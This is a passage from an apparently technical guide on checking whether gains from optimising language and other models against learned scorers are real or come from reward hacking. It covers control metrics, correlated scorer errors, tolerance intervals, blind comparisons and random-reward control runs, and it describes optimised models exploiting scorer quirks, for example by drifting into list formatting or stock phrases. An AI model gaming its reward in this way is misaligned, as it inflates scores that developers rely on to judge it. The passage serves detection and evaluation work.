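It is best to choose the controls before the run and to use more than one. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) used one metric, KIWI22, only to pick the best of several candidate translations. The paper evaluated the chosen translations with five other automatic metrics, and with human ratings for English to Japanese. Two of the five, BLEU and ChrF++, count matching strings of text, so they can't have inherited errors from a neural network.

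The controls also must not influence any decision during development. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) trained small translation models on 80,000 sentence pairs from a pool of 10 million. They picked the pairs at random for one model and with a different metric for each of three others. On each metric, the best score went to the model whose training data that metric had selected, even though none of the metrics was used as a reward. A developer who uses a control to filter data, tune settings or pick the best checkpoint is therefore optimising against it too. At least one control should stay unused until the final evaluation.

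Raw cosines from different encoders aren't comparable. In *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (2024), passages had an average cosine of 0.685 with unrelated search queries under one encoder, E5, and 0.016 under another, MiniLM. The remedy is to score a sample of ordinary outputs from the starting model with both scorers and to express each later score as

z = (score − ordinary mean) / ordinary standard deviation

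Suppose ordinary outputs average 0.78 on the optimised scorer, with a standard deviation of 0.04, and 0.30 on the control, with a standard deviation of 0.12. After training, the averages rise to 0.90 and 0.54. The rise in raw cosine is twice as large on the control, but it is 2.0 standard deviations, compared with 3.0 on the optimised scorer, so the control gap is 1.0.

The last step is to plot both gains against optimisation pressure, measured by the number of drafts, the number of training steps or the KL divergence from the starting model. The shape of the curves matters as much as the final gap. If the control score levels off halfway through while the optimised score keeps rising, the later gains probably came only from error in the embedding model being optimised. If the control score falls, the outputs may be getting worse.

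### What the gap measures

In the earlier best-of-100 example, true quality had a standard deviation of 1 and scorer error one of 0.5. The winning draft's score was 2.80 above average, of which 2.24 was true quality and 0.56 was error. Now add a control whose errors are equally large and have a correlation of ρ with those of the optimised scorer. Selecting for one scorer's error then also selects for part of the other's, and on average

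control gain = 2.24 + ρ × 0.56

control gap = (1 − ρ) × 0.56

| Correlation of errors | Gain on optimised scorer | Gain on control | Control gap | Actual gain in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 0.3 | 2.80 | 2.41 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| 0.6 | 2.80 | 2.58 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| 0.9 | 2.80 | 2.75 | 0.06 | 0.56 |

If the two scorers' errors have a correlation of 0.6, the gap between their scores shows less than half of the exploited error. Shared errors don't show up in the gap, so a small gap suggests little exploitation only if there is reason to believe the scorers make different errors.

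If ρ were known, dividing the gap by 1 − ρ would recover the full error. A developer can estimate ρ by having people grade a few hundred ordinary outputs, subtracting the grades from each scorer's scores, and correlating the two sets of differences. The graders' mistakes enter both sets, which makes the estimate too high. The estimate also comes from ordinary outputs, and the correlation may differ for optimised ones.

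A poor control causes the opposite problem. Suppose its errors are independent but have a standard deviation of 1. Its score still rises by 2.24 on the scale of true quality, but its scores on ordinary outputs now vary more, with a standard deviation of 1.41, so the gain is only 1.59 standard deviations. The optimised scorer gains 2.51, which leaves a gap of 0.92, compared with 0.50 for the better control. A large gap can therefore mean that the control is weak, so the gap has to be compared with how much the two scorers disagree on ordinary outputs.

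### How alike the errors of different models are

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured how a control model's scores change when it comes from the same pretraining run as the reward model it checks. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five copies of the language model T5 that differed only in their random seed. They fine-tuned each copy five times per task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size with nearly equal accuracy on ordinary data. They then used one reward model to pick the best of up to 64 outputs and scored the selected outputs with the others.

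The reward model used to select the outputs gave them the highest scores. Reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained copy of the base model scored them lower, and those fine-tuned from separately pretrained copies scored them lower still. The difference persisted from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. A control model that differs only in its fine-tuning seed therefore still overrates the outputs.

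Reward models that were pretrained separately still shared many errors. When the team trained an assistant by reinforcement learning against each of five such models, the share of answers in list form rose to about 50 percent in three of the runs, compared with about 8 percent in the human preference data. A control model from this group would probably have given the lists high scores too. The team also evaluated the answers with two larger models: a reward model trained on the same preference data, and PaLM 2, which was not trained on that data. Evaluation with PaLM 2 revealed more reward hacking.

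Pombal and colleagues found a similar problem in translation. Their system generated 20 candidate translations per sentence and chose the one that a metric rated most similar to the other candidates. The table shows how average English-to-Chinese scores changed compared with ordinary decoding.

| Metric used for choosing | COMET | BLEURT | COMETKIWI | XCOMET | ChrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
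| COMET | +1.16 | −0.34 | +0.72 | +0.68 | −3.48 | −4.25 |
| BLEURT | −0.16 | +1.44 | +0.42 | +0.34 | −4.32 | −5.32 |

A developer who optimised COMET would report a success if they checked the result with XCOMET but a failure if they checked it with BLEU. As in the earlier COMET training run, part of the fall in BLEU may only reflect different wording. But when the team compared COMET with human ratings of a similar system, COMET again showed larger gains than the ratings supported. They also found that choosing translations with BLEURT inflated COMET relative to ChrF for individual sentences, though less than choosing with COMET did. BLEURT and COMET scores correlate at 0.75 across individual translations, which the team attributes to similar training data and architectures.

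There is more evidence on how similar embedding models' vectors are than on how similar their errors are. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Caspari, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2024) compared 19 models using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how well the similarities between all pairs of texts under one model match those under another, with 1 meaning a perfect match. Most pairs of models had high values. But when two models each retrieved their ten closest passages for a query, the number of shared passages divided by the number of distinct ones was mostly below 0.5, meaning that they shared at most six of the ten. Two models can therefore arrange texts similarly overall but differ in which texts are closest, and an optimiser works on the closest ones.

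An embedding model's name is a poor guide to whether it is independent of another model. Caspari and colleagues found that bge-large, UAE-Large and mxbai-embed-large produce almost identical embeddings, although only one belongs to the BGE family. In *When the Bill Falls* (2026), bge-base had a CKA of 0.82 with e5-base, a model from another family, but only 0.77 with bge-small and 0.72 with bge-m3. A developer can compute these similarities on task outputs before choosing a control.

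Two accurate models should agree because both are accurate, so similar vectors don't prove that their errors are similar. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids this problem by counting how often two language models give the same answer when both are wrong. Models that shared a developer or base architecture did this more often, as did more accurate models. Picking the two best models on a leaderboard may therefore be a bad way to get independent errors. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that models with similar algorithms or input features also tend to make similar errors.

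Embedding models of very different design can share the same errors. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tested eight retrieval models on 250 questions, such as who published a certain video game. Each model scored two documents per question. One repeated the game's name but didn't mention the publisher. The other contained the answer, with four unrelated sentences on either side. The best model, ReasonIR-8B, scored the document with the answer higher in 8 percent of cases, and the worst did so in 0.4 percent. The padding makes this a harsh test, since most of the second document is off topic. But if optimising against any one of these models produced outputs that repeat names from the question, the other seven would be poor controls, because they could reward the repetition too.

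Many models also share the weakness in handling negation that the earlier audits found, but to varying degrees. *Sentence Smith* (2025) tested text encoders on edited sentences, and sentence-t5-large did best in every category of edit. A developer can therefore look for a control model that passes the probes the optimised scorer failed.

*GASLITEing the Retrieval* reports that texts optimised against one embedding model rarely work on another unless both belong to the same family. This fits the Kaggle contest, where "lucrarea" also affected other T5-based encoders. Re-scoring is therefore good at catching strange strings that exploit one model's quirks, but much worse at catching habits such as repetition, extra length or reused wording, which raise scores under many models.

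The best control has a different base model, different training data and a different training objective. Re-scoring with it takes little work. *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026) used an MPNet encoder to measure how similar different language models' descriptions of the same patient were, then repeated the measurement on all 15,000 descriptions with BGE-base, which differs from MPNet in all three respects. The three prompting methods ranked in the same order, with similar differences between them. Nobody had optimised the texts against MPNet, so this checked the similarity measurement but did not test for exploitation.

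### Three scores for designed molecules

Drug designers tested for this kind of overfitting systematically before most language-model developers did. Their generators propose molecules, and a trained classifier predicts whether each molecule will be active against a chosen protein. The classifier receives a fingerprint, a list of 1,024 bits that record which small chemical groups the molecule contains, instead of a trained embedding. The set-up is otherwise the same, with a fixed model that scores a vector and an optimiser that looks for inputs with high scores.

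Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues published the design in 2019, in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*. For each of three proteins (EGFR, JAK2 and DRD2), they split a set of tested molecules into two halves with the same share of active ones, then trained three random forests. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, and its score here is the share of trees that vote "active".

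| Score | Training data | Random seed | What a gap would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation score | First half | A | – |
| Model control score | First half | B | Errors specific to one trained model |
| Data control score | Second half | – | Errors specific to one sample of data |

Only the optimisation score guided the search. The team ran each of three optimisers ten times per protein: a genetic algorithm that mutates and recombines molecules, a neural network that generates molecules as text and is trained on its best attempts, and a swarm search through a space of molecule vectors.

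The summary *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation* reports that the optimisation score rose faster than both control scores for all three proteins and all three optimisers. The data control score sometimes stagnated or fell while the optimisation score kept rising. The gap to the data control was larger than the gap to the model control, so the sample of training molecules mattered more than the seed. The designed molecules also resembled active molecules from the first half more than those from the second. Renz and colleagues concluded that high scores "can overfit to the scoring model", and recommended stopping a run once the control scores level off.

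All three classifiers used the same fingerprints, the same type of model and data from the same source. Any error from these would have raised all three scores together, so the gaps could have understated the total error. A later objection, however, was that the gaps had been misinterpreted.

### Disagreement before any optimisation

Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, pointed out that Renz and colleagues had assumed, without testing it, that their three classifiers agree on ordinary molecules with high scores. If the classifiers don't agree on those molecules, a gap between their scores during optimisation isn't evidence against the optimiser. Similar overall accuracy doesn't guarantee that they agree.

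To check it, they set aside 10 percent of the molecules before splitting the rest into the two halves. Few of these molecules scored high, so they enlarged the set tenfold with close chemical relatives, made by swapping the groups attached to certain rings. The relatives needed no laboratory results, because the aim was only to compare the classifiers with each other.

The average difference between the optimisation score and the data control score grew with the optimisation score, and reached about 0.3 for the highest-scoring molecules in all three datasets. For EGFR, the top molecules had optimisation scores between 0.5 and 0.6 but data control scores below 0.2. Simply picking ordinary molecules with high optimisation scores would therefore have produced a large gap. The small number of active molecules helps to explain this. The EGFR set had 842 molecules, only 40 of them active, so each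 classifier learned from about 18 active molecules.

Langevin and colleagues then asked what control scores one should expect if the designed molecules were no different from ordinary ones with the same optimisation score. They answered with a tolerance interval, a range that should contain a stated share of a population, here 95 percent. They built it as follows:

1. Score the held-out molecules with both classifiers.
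2. Divide the range of optimisation scores into 25 equal bins, and record the control scores of the held-out molecules in each bin.
3. At a given point in the run, take the optimisation score of each designed molecule and draw ten control scores at random from the matching bin.
4. Pool the draws and find the range that contains 95 percent of them.
5. Check whether the actual control scores fall below that range.

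For example, suppose the ordinary outputs in one bin have control scores between 0.10 and 0.35. An optimised output in that bin with a control score of 0.20 is within the normal range, even if its optimisation score is 0.55. A control score of 0.02 would mean that the optimiser had found something unlike the ordinary high-scoring outputs.

In all three datasets, the control scores stayed above the lower end of the interval. For EGFR and DRD2, ordinary molecules with high scores resembled the first half of the data more than the second, just as the designed ones had. The team concluded that disagreement between the classifiers could explain the original results without any failure of the optimisers, but conceded that this doesn't rule out some exploitation by the optimisers.

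The interval may have been too wide. As described, it seems to cover the scores of individual molecules, but the team compared it with curves that average over many molecules, and averages vary much less. In the best-of-100 example with independent errors, 95 percent of individual drafts that score 2.80 have a control score between 0.93 and 3.56. The average control score over 200 such drafts should be between 2.15 and 2.34. An average of 1.5 would be far below that range but well inside the interval for individual drafts.

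### Two tasks where the gap nearly vanished

Langevin and colleagues also built two tasks in which the classifiers agreed from the start. For the protein ALDH1, they used 173 chemically related molecules. They set 45 aside, matched the other 128 into pairs of similar molecules, and split each pair between the two halves. For JAK2, they kept the data and changed the classifiers. They used 200 trees instead of 100 and required at least three training molecules at the end of every branch instead of one, which makes it harder for a tree to memorise single molecules. They ran the same three optimisers and this time found no major difference between the optimisation and control scores.

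This result supports their explanation, but two other changes may have contributed. They started the optimisers from the held-out molecules, whereas Renz and colleagues had used a random sample from a large general database. Starting closer to the training data probably kept the search in a region where the classifiers were more reliable. In the ALDH1 task, the pairing also gave the two classifiers nearly matching training sets, which should make their errors more correlated. Under the two-scorer arithmetic, a higher correlation shrinks the gap even if the errors are as large as before. The JAK2 result is more convincing in this respect, because the changed forests should have made fewer errors from memorisation.

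Even when the control scores matched, the designed molecules were often poor. The neural network produced chains of sulphur atoms and repeated rings that no drug chemist would want. Such molecules might conceivably be active against the protein, so they don't prove that the activity scores were wrong, but they show that three similar classifiers can agree on useless outputs. A later review, *Generative Deep Learning for de Novo Drug Design*, still lists exploiting biases in the scoring function among the risks of this approach.

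### Why an explained gap still matters

Even when ordinary disagreement explains a gap, part of the gain can be error. In the best-of-100 example with an independent control, ordinary drafts with an optimised score of s have an average control score of 0.8s. The winner scores 2.80, so its expected control score is 0.8 × 2.80 = 2.24, which matches its actual control score. The winner is therefore typical for its score and would pass the tolerance test, even though 0.56 of its 2.80 is error.

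The same holds for any selection based only on the optimised score, which changes how many drafts score highly but not the distribution of control scores among drafts with a given optimised score. Best-of-n from the starting model should therefore fail the tolerance test only by chance, if the comparison uses ordinary drafts for the same prompts. A search that constructs new outputs can fail it more often than that, because it isn't limited to ordinary drafts.

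Langevin and colleagues showed that the gaps were not evidence that the optimiser had sought out unusual errors in the classifiers, but they did not show that the high scores were accurate. Someone who synthesised the EGFR molecules would still be wrong to expect the activity that the optimisation score predicted. In their account the classifiers are at fault, so the natural remedy is better data or a better scorer rather than a different optimiser.

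MINTADJUST, a method from Pombal and colleagues, learns to predict the optimised metric from several other metrics, using translations from systems that nobody had optimised for it. For an optimised system, the prediction replaces the inflated score. On a 2024 set of translations with human ratings, MINTADJUST ranked translations and systems more accurately than leading metrics for most language pairs. The adjustment corrects for ordinary selection as well as for exotic errors, but it can overcorrect when the controls are noisy. In the best-of-100 example, a control score of 2.24 would predict an optimised score of only 0.8 × 2.24 = 1.79, which is below the true quality. Using several metrics should reduce this problem.

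### Three verdicts

A developer can combine the control gap and the tolerance interval as follows.

| Result | Verdict | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Hardly any gap, and the controls' errors are known to differ | The gain is probably real | Confirm it on the task itself |
| A gap, but control scores inside the interval | Part of the gain is ordinary scorer error | Rely on the control's gain and improve the scorer |
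| Control scores below the interval | The optimiser has probably found unusual errors | Stop, read the outputs and go back to an earlier version |

If the gap is very small but the controls are closely related to the optimised scorer, the test is inconclusive. A result inside a very wide interval is also weak evidence, because almost any result will fall inside the interval when two scorers barely agree on ordinary outputs. The interval also assumes that the usual relation between the scorers holds for better outputs. If training has taught a model a good new style that the control underrates, the model's control scores can fall below the interval for a harmless reason, so somebody has to read the outputs before reaching the third verdict.

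### Applying the design to embedding models

A team that trains its own encoder can copy the three-score design by training one encoder for the reward, a second on the same text pairs with another seed, and a third on different pairs. Eisenstein and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Bai and co-workers, who trained two reward models on separate parts of a set of human preferences and optimised a language model against one of them. Both scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the language model moved away from its starting point. Both reward models came from base models with the same pretraining data, so the gap may have understated the hacking. The team should therefore add a control encoder with a different pretrained base.

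Retraining an off-the-shelf encoder is usually impractical, but existing models can serve as approximate controls. A sibling from the same model family can stand in for the model control, and an encoder with a different base model and training data can stand in for the data control. A scorer that uses no embeddings adds a further check. If the optimised score rises much more than the sibling's score, the optimiser is probably exploiting quirks of one model. If the sibling's score also rises but the unrelated encoder's doesn't, the optimiser is probably exploiting errors shared across the family.

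All these controls may still share wrong reference answers, which a different encoder can't correct. At least one control should therefore use separately written references or no references at all.

The comparison sample should be ordinary drafts from the starting model for the same prompts as the final evaluation. For example, 100 drafts for each of 200 prompts gives 20,000 drafts to score. Some prompts get higher scores whatever the draft, so before binning the drafts, the developer should subtract each prompt's average score from the scores of its drafts, separately for each scorer. Otherwise an ordinary draft for an easy prompt can end up in the same bin as an exceptional draft for a hard one.

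The developer then sorts the drafts into bins by optimised score. For each of the 200 optimised outputs, the developer draws one control score from the matching bin, then averages the 200 draws. After a thousand repeats, the middle 95 percent of the averages is the interval for the average control score. Suppose the optimised scorer has gained 3.0 standard deviations and the control 2.0, as in the earlier example, and the interval runs from 1.9 to 2.3. The control's gain is inside the interval, so the gap of 1.0 is ordinary disagreement, and the control supports only about two thirds of the reported gain. A control gain of 1.2 would be below the interval and would point to unusual errors.

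The highest bins will often contain few ordinary drafts. The developer can fill them by sampling more drafts and keeping only those with high optimised scores, which doesn't bias the comparison because the selection doesn't use the control score. After a long training run, the optimised outputs may score higher than any ordinary draft the developer can feasibly sample. The developer then has no ordinary disagreement to compare them with, and extrapolating from the lower bins would be a guess. The control gap still shows that the scorers disagree, but determining which is right requires human grading or a direct test of the task.

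## Checking whether capability improved

Two scorers can agree that outputs improved because they did or because both scorers make the same mistake. To find out which, a developer has to check the outputs directly, for example by running the code or asking people to compare outputs without telling them which model wrote each one. Even a real improvement may have a cause other than the reward, so the developer also needs control runs.

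### Outcomes that a program can check

Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, used similarity as a reward and then tested the result by an outcome that similarity plays no part in. Their models repaired bugs in software projects. Running a project's tests on every attempted fix is slow, so during training they compared each fix with the one a human programmer had written. The reward was

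- 1 if the two fixes matched exactly,
- 0 if the model had left the code unchanged,
- −1 if a program could not parse the fix,
- a similarity score between 0 and 1 in all other cases.

This score is the probability that a language model, Kimi-Dev-72B, assigned to "YES" when asked whether the two fixes were similar in meaning. It is not a cosine between embeddings. In other runs, the team used lexical similarity, which compares the text of the fixes directly.

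They then tested the models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports with tests that a correct fix must pass. The table shows the percentage of bugs fixed, averaged over four attempts each.

| Reward in training | Given the right files | Given four files found automatically |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 41.7 | 38.8 |
| Lexical similarity | 42.6 | 41.2 |
| Lexical, scores below 0.5 set to 0 | 42.8 | 41.6 |
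| Language model's similarity score | 43.0 | 42.3 |
| The same, scores below 0.5 set to 0 | 42.9 | 42.1 |

Every trained model fixed more bugs than the starting model, so the gains in similarity did not come entirely from scorer error. The differences in results between the rewards are too small to rank them. When the files were found automatically, the best run with the language model's score beat the best lexical run by 0.7 points, or 14 of 2,000 attempts.

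It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the reward. Training prompts often included irrelevant files, which were absent from the model's earlier training on code repair. The model gained 3.5 points when test prompts could contain such files and 1.3 when they didn't, so practice at ignoring them may explain part of the gain. Neither reward used embeddings, so the result doesn't show that a reward based on cosine similarity would have worked as well.

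The pass rate rises with the score if a gain is real, but stays flat or falls if the gain comes from fitting to noise. To recognise a mixture of the two, a developer needs to know how large a rise to expect. Suppose that 40 percent of the starting model's outputs with a score near 0.70 pass the tests, and 60 percent of those near 0.80 do. If training raises the average score from 0.70 to 0.80 but the pass rate only from 40 to 45 percent, the pass rate has risen by a quarter of the 20 percentage points that the score implied.

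The outcome should be an average over many attempts, because a single good result may be luck. For this reason, Huang and colleagues rejected the highest total reward as a measure of their game-playing agents.

### Blind comparison by people

No program can check whether a translation reads well. Instead, people can compare the outputs of the starting and trained models for the same prompt, in random order and without knowing which is which. If the trained model wins W comparisons and loses L, with ties left out, then

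z = (W − L) / √(W + L)

measures its lead in standard deviations. A value above about 2 would be unusual if the two models were equally good. It helps to ask about several qualities separately, because a mixture often appears as a lead on one and a deficit on another.

*Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (Shu, Yoo and Ha, 2021) used BLEURT as a reward for translation from four languages into English. BLEURT rose for all four, but BLEU fell for three. For Japanese, BLEURT rose from 0.154 to 0.202 while BLEU fell from 28.8 to 20.8, which could easily be mistaken for reward hacking.

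They then read 40 translations, ten from each language, drawn at random from those where BLEURT had risen by at least 0.3 and smoothed BLEU had fallen by at least 3 percent. Of these, 25 were better than the starting model's translations, 10 were about as good and 5 were worse. Most of the improvements were words closer in meaning to the reference. Chance is unlikely to explain 25 wins and 5 losses (z = 3.7). The result is stronger evidence of improvement because scorer error should be concentrated in translations with such large BLEURT gains. However, the researchers judged the translations themselves, apparently knowing which model had produced them.

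Shu and colleagues' blind comparison gave a weaker result. Paid online workers compared 50 pairs of translations for each of three languages, with three workers per pair. The BLEURT-trained model beat the starting model on coverage (how much of the meaning it kept) in 23 percent of pairs and lost in 17 percent. They call this a clear sign of improvement, but it is about 35 wins and 26 losses, a gap that could easily be chance (z = 1.2). The model was level with the starting model on fluency and barely ahead on adequacy, where it lost slightly more often than it won for Japanese. A model trained on smoothed BLEU had a larger lead over the starting model on adequacy, 26 to 16 percent, even though its scores had hardly changed.

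These results suggest that training on BLEURT gave only a small average improvement here but did not produce nonsense. This fits the later finding that BLEURT training did little harm when models translated into English but ruined translations into other languages.

Many developers replace human judges with a language model, which is cheaper but may favour long or heavily formatted answers. The ArenaHard benchmark uses such a judge and also has a version that adjusts for style. Wang and colleagues report both scores for a model they trained in three ways with a small reward model.

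| Training method | ArenaHard | Adjusted for style |
|---|---|---|
| Loss averaged over tokens | 46.6 | 43.1 |
| Loss averaged over whole answers | 48.7 | 46.6 |
| The same, with extreme rewards limited | 50.8 | 45.8 |

The last change raised the plain score by 2.1 points but lowered the adjusted score by 0.8, so the apparent improvement was probably style. From the first row to the last, the plain score rose by 4.2 points and the adjusted score by 2.7. About two thirds of the gain therefore remained after the adjustment, which is consistent with a mixture of improved capability and style.

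### Transfer and removal

A model that has become better at Tibetan should also do better at a related task it wasn't trained on. A habit that only raises the cosine similarity with the training references doesn't help with that task. Partial transfer is hard to interpret, because the model may have learned a narrow skill, or part of the gain may not reflect skill.

A removal test is more direct if the developer already suspects a particular feature. Suppose training raises the average cosine from 0.70 to 0.82, and many of the new answers end with the same polite sentence. Deleting the sentence lowers the average to 0.75, so it accounts for 0.07 of the 0.12 gain. If readers find the shortened answers just as good, that 0.07 is scorer error. The remaining 0.05 may be real or may depend on a feature that nobody has noticed. If the average had instead fallen to 0.70 with readers still satisfied,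 the whole gain would have been scorer error, and if it had not fallen at all, the sentence would not have contributed to the gain.

Two further edits make this test more reliable. Deleting another sentence of the same length shows how much any shortening lowers the score. If the polite sentence is responsible for the higher score, adding it to the starting model's answers should raise their score by a similar amount.

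The feature can be as small as a name. Shu and colleagues made two translations that differed only in a surname and were about equally good, but BLEURT gave them clearly different scores.

When no single feature stands out, an independent language model can reword the answers of both the starting and the trained model. Rewording may lower all the scores, so the test should compare the gap between the two models' scores before and after rewording. If the trained model's lead shrinks from 0.12 to 0.03, three quarters of it depended on wording. But a capable paraphraser may also correct mistakes in the starting model's answers, which would make a real gain look like fitting to noise. A person should therefore check a sample of the reworded answers.

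### Control runs

None of these tests shows that the reward caused the improvement. To check this, a developer can repeat the training with the same prompts, settings and number of steps, but with rewards unrelated to output quality. A coin toss can replace a pass-or-fail reward. For a cosine reward, it is better to score each prompt's outputs as usual and then shuffle the scores among them. Shuffling keeps the average and spread of the rewards the same, but good outputs are no more likely than bad ones to get a high reward.

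Suppose the real run raises the pass rate by 12 points. If the shuffled run raises it by 1, the information in the reward mattered. If the shuffled run also raises it by 12, there is no evidence that the information mattered. A shuffled gain of 5 would suggest that roughly 7 points came from that information, though the two effects needn't add up.

*TR-ICRL* (2026) found such a mixture in a related setting, where the model reads messages about its rewards in the prompt. With Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy was lower with false messages than with real ones, but still higher than the plain baseline. The paper suggests that on hard questions, even a false message correctly marks the model's answer as wrong, which leads the model to reconsider.

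A developer can also train the model with each output scored against the reference for a different prompt. These scores no longer reward the right content, but they still reward any stock phrases that are close to every reference. If this training also raises the cosine similarity with the correct references, the model has probably learned to produce generic text.

Another control, which needs no training, is to run best-of-n on the starting model and test whether the highest-scoring outputs succeed. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as a way to get best-of-n performance from a single output. If the trained model's single outputs match best-of-16 on both score and outcome, training has removed the need to draw 16 samples but may not have added any new ability. If they score higher but pass no more tests, the extra score is probably error.

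A stricter comparison counts a task as solved if any of the n outputs passes. In the bug-fixing experiment with automatically found files, training with the language model's similarity score raised the share of tasks solved at least once in four attempts from 54.4 to 56.4 percent, and the success rate of single attempts from 38.8 to 42.3 percent. Training therefore seems to have improved the reliability of existing abilities more than it added new ones.

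*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) argues that a pass-or-fail reward can't produce behaviour that the starting model never samples, but that a reward that is detailed and accurate enough can. A cosine similarity is detailed, but these tests have to establish whether it is accurate.

### When random rewards raise the score

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) showed how misleading a benchmark gain can be without a control run. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open maths model, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Rewards for correct answers raised its accuracy by 29.1 percentage points, random rewards by 21.4 points, and rewards for matching incorrect answers by 24.1 points. The same rewards often brought no gain for Llama3 and OLMo2 models.

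Their explanation is that training strengthened a habit the model already had. Before training, it wrote 65 percent of its solutions in a style resembling Python code, without running the code. After training with spurious rewards, that share rose to over 90 percent. This model's answers tend to be better when it uses that style.

The training algorithm could favour the model's existing habits through clipping, which limits how much one update can change a token's probability. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a limit of 20 percent. A token with a probability of 0.50 can rise to 0.60 before it reaches the limit. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the limit would be 1.02, which is above the maximum possible probability, so clipping never stops it from rising. Random rewards raise and lower a token's probability equally often, but clipping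 leaves a small net push towards tokens that were already likely.

Wu and colleagues think this helped the model recall answers it had memorised. They ran a removal test, showing the model only the first 60 percent of each problem. The Qwen model completed 54.6 percent of the MATH-500 problems word for word and answered 53.6 percent correctly. Llama3.1-8B completed 3.8 percent and answered 2.4 percent correctly. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, the Qwen model completed none and answered 2 percent correctly.

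The starting score was also too low. The Qwen base model did much worse when the researchers put the questions in the official chat format, and much of the apparent gain from training only restored the accuracy it had without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including the one by Shao and colleagues, with official or standardised results. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the untrained model when the untrained model is given a good prompt.

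To rule out memorisation, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps. Training with correct rewards raised the Qwen model's average above the best of 16 attempts by the starting model, whereas random rewards gave at most small, unstable gains. Gupta and Joshi report that the gains from random rewards also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a recent maths contest.

But memorisation can't be the whole explanation. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found similar gains in Llama and QwQ models and calculated that the bias from clipping is too small to provide a useful learning signal. They suggest that a stronger model benefits because it writes fewer wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce.

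Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, then found large gains on newly generated school maths problems. They used saved versions of OLMo-2-7B from different stages of its original training. One version started at 13.5 percent accuracy and gained an average of 26.8 points from random rewards. Its eight runs varied widely, and the four that ended between 59 and 77.5 percent produced most of the gain. Across twelve versions from the same stage, the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to this 26.8-point gain.

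They also trained this version and an earlier one on exactly the same answers with the same random rewards. The later version gained more, 4.5 points compared with 0.6 on one set of answers and 13.7 compared with 2.9 on another. Both versions saw the same number of wrong answers that happened to earn a reward, so that number can't explain the difference. Mao and colleagues also replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, accuracy rose from 20.5 percent to as much as 68.5 percent. Without the instruction, it stayed between 14.5 and 23 percent. The model apparently already had abilities that it used unreliably, and training on almost anything that resembled a maths task could bring them out.

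Gupta and Joshi consider the cause an open question. Random rewards can raise a benchmark score whether the model is recalling answers or using its abilities better, so a developer has reason to test for this effect either way. The lay summary of *Spurious Rewards* recommends control runs with random rewards, along with tests on several model families. The spread in Mao and colleagues' results shows that one control run is not enough. The control must also use the same prompts as the real run, since *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* found that random rewards on a broad range of prompts severely damaged capability.

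### What the two embedding-reward systems measured

The first section described two language models trained on cosine rewards, one for Tibetan and one that imitated a stronger parent model. The evidence for the Tibetan model is much better, because Zhang and colleagues compared it with its starting point and with a model trained by imitation on all the same data.

| Measure | Before the reward | After the reward | Imitation only |
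|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, BLEU | 0.395 | 0.452 | 0.601 |
| Translation, similarity | 0.559 | 0.716 | 0.828 |
| Headlines, ROUGE-L | 0.220 | 0.253 | 0.310 |
| Headlines, similarity | 0.577 | 0.640 | 0.650 |

BLEU and ROUGE-L, which both measure text overlap, rose, so part of the gain was probably real. But imitation produced higher similarity on both tasks without optimising for it, so the rise in similarity is not evidence that the cosine reward was the better way to use the data.

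GPT-5.2 also compared the outputs blind. It preferred the imitation model's translations by 59.2 to 33.5 percent, but the reward-trained model's headlines by 51.2 to 35.1 percent. The headline result is the best evidence that the cosine reward produced something that text overlap doesn't measure. But no people rated the outputs, and GPT-5.2 did not compare them with outputs from before training with the reward.

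A transfer test was inconclusive. The team gave both translation models 1,000 headlines to learn from. The reward-trained model then scored higher on similarity (0.569 to 0.546), the kind of measure it had been trained to raise, but slightly lower on ROUGE-L (0.192 to 0.194).

A program could check only one outcome, a Chinese reading test that measured whether the models had kept their old abilities. After translation training, the reward-trained model scored 47.0 and the imitation model 41.8. The cosine reward may not be the cause of the higher score, since the reward run used a learning rate 40 times smaller. However, both models ended up at about the same average KL divergence from the original model on Chinese text. A run with shuffled rewards would help settle the question, but the team reports none.

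They did train with other rewards, but they compared the results only by similarity. A reward that combined BLEU with the language check, without using embeddings, raised similarity to 0.638. So about half of the gain in similarity could be achieved without optimising for similarity. The BLEU scores of these runs would have shown whether the other half was more than a better fit to the encoder.

For the parent-and-child system, Plashchinsky reports the reward, the entropy of the outputs and the KL divergence, none of which measures correctness. The comparison runs used a correctness checker to supply the reward, but Plashchinsky doesn't report how many of the similarity-trained child's answers passed this check.

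The average reward sets only an upper limit on the share of perfect copies. In the sentence-copying task, a perfect copy earns 1, so an average reward between 0.6 and 0.8 means that at most 60 to 80 percent of the outputs were perfect, and the true share could be zero. Plashchinsky raised the cosine to the fourth power, so a child that made a mistake in every sentence but always reached a cosine of 0.91 would still average 0.69.

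The results for rewriting happy sentences as sad ones are more concerning. The reward jumped to about 0.4 and stayed there while the entropy fell almost to zero, which could mean that the trained model had settled on a few stock phrases. Plashchinsky did not keep the trained models but released the code, so anyone can repeat the runs and apply the checker.

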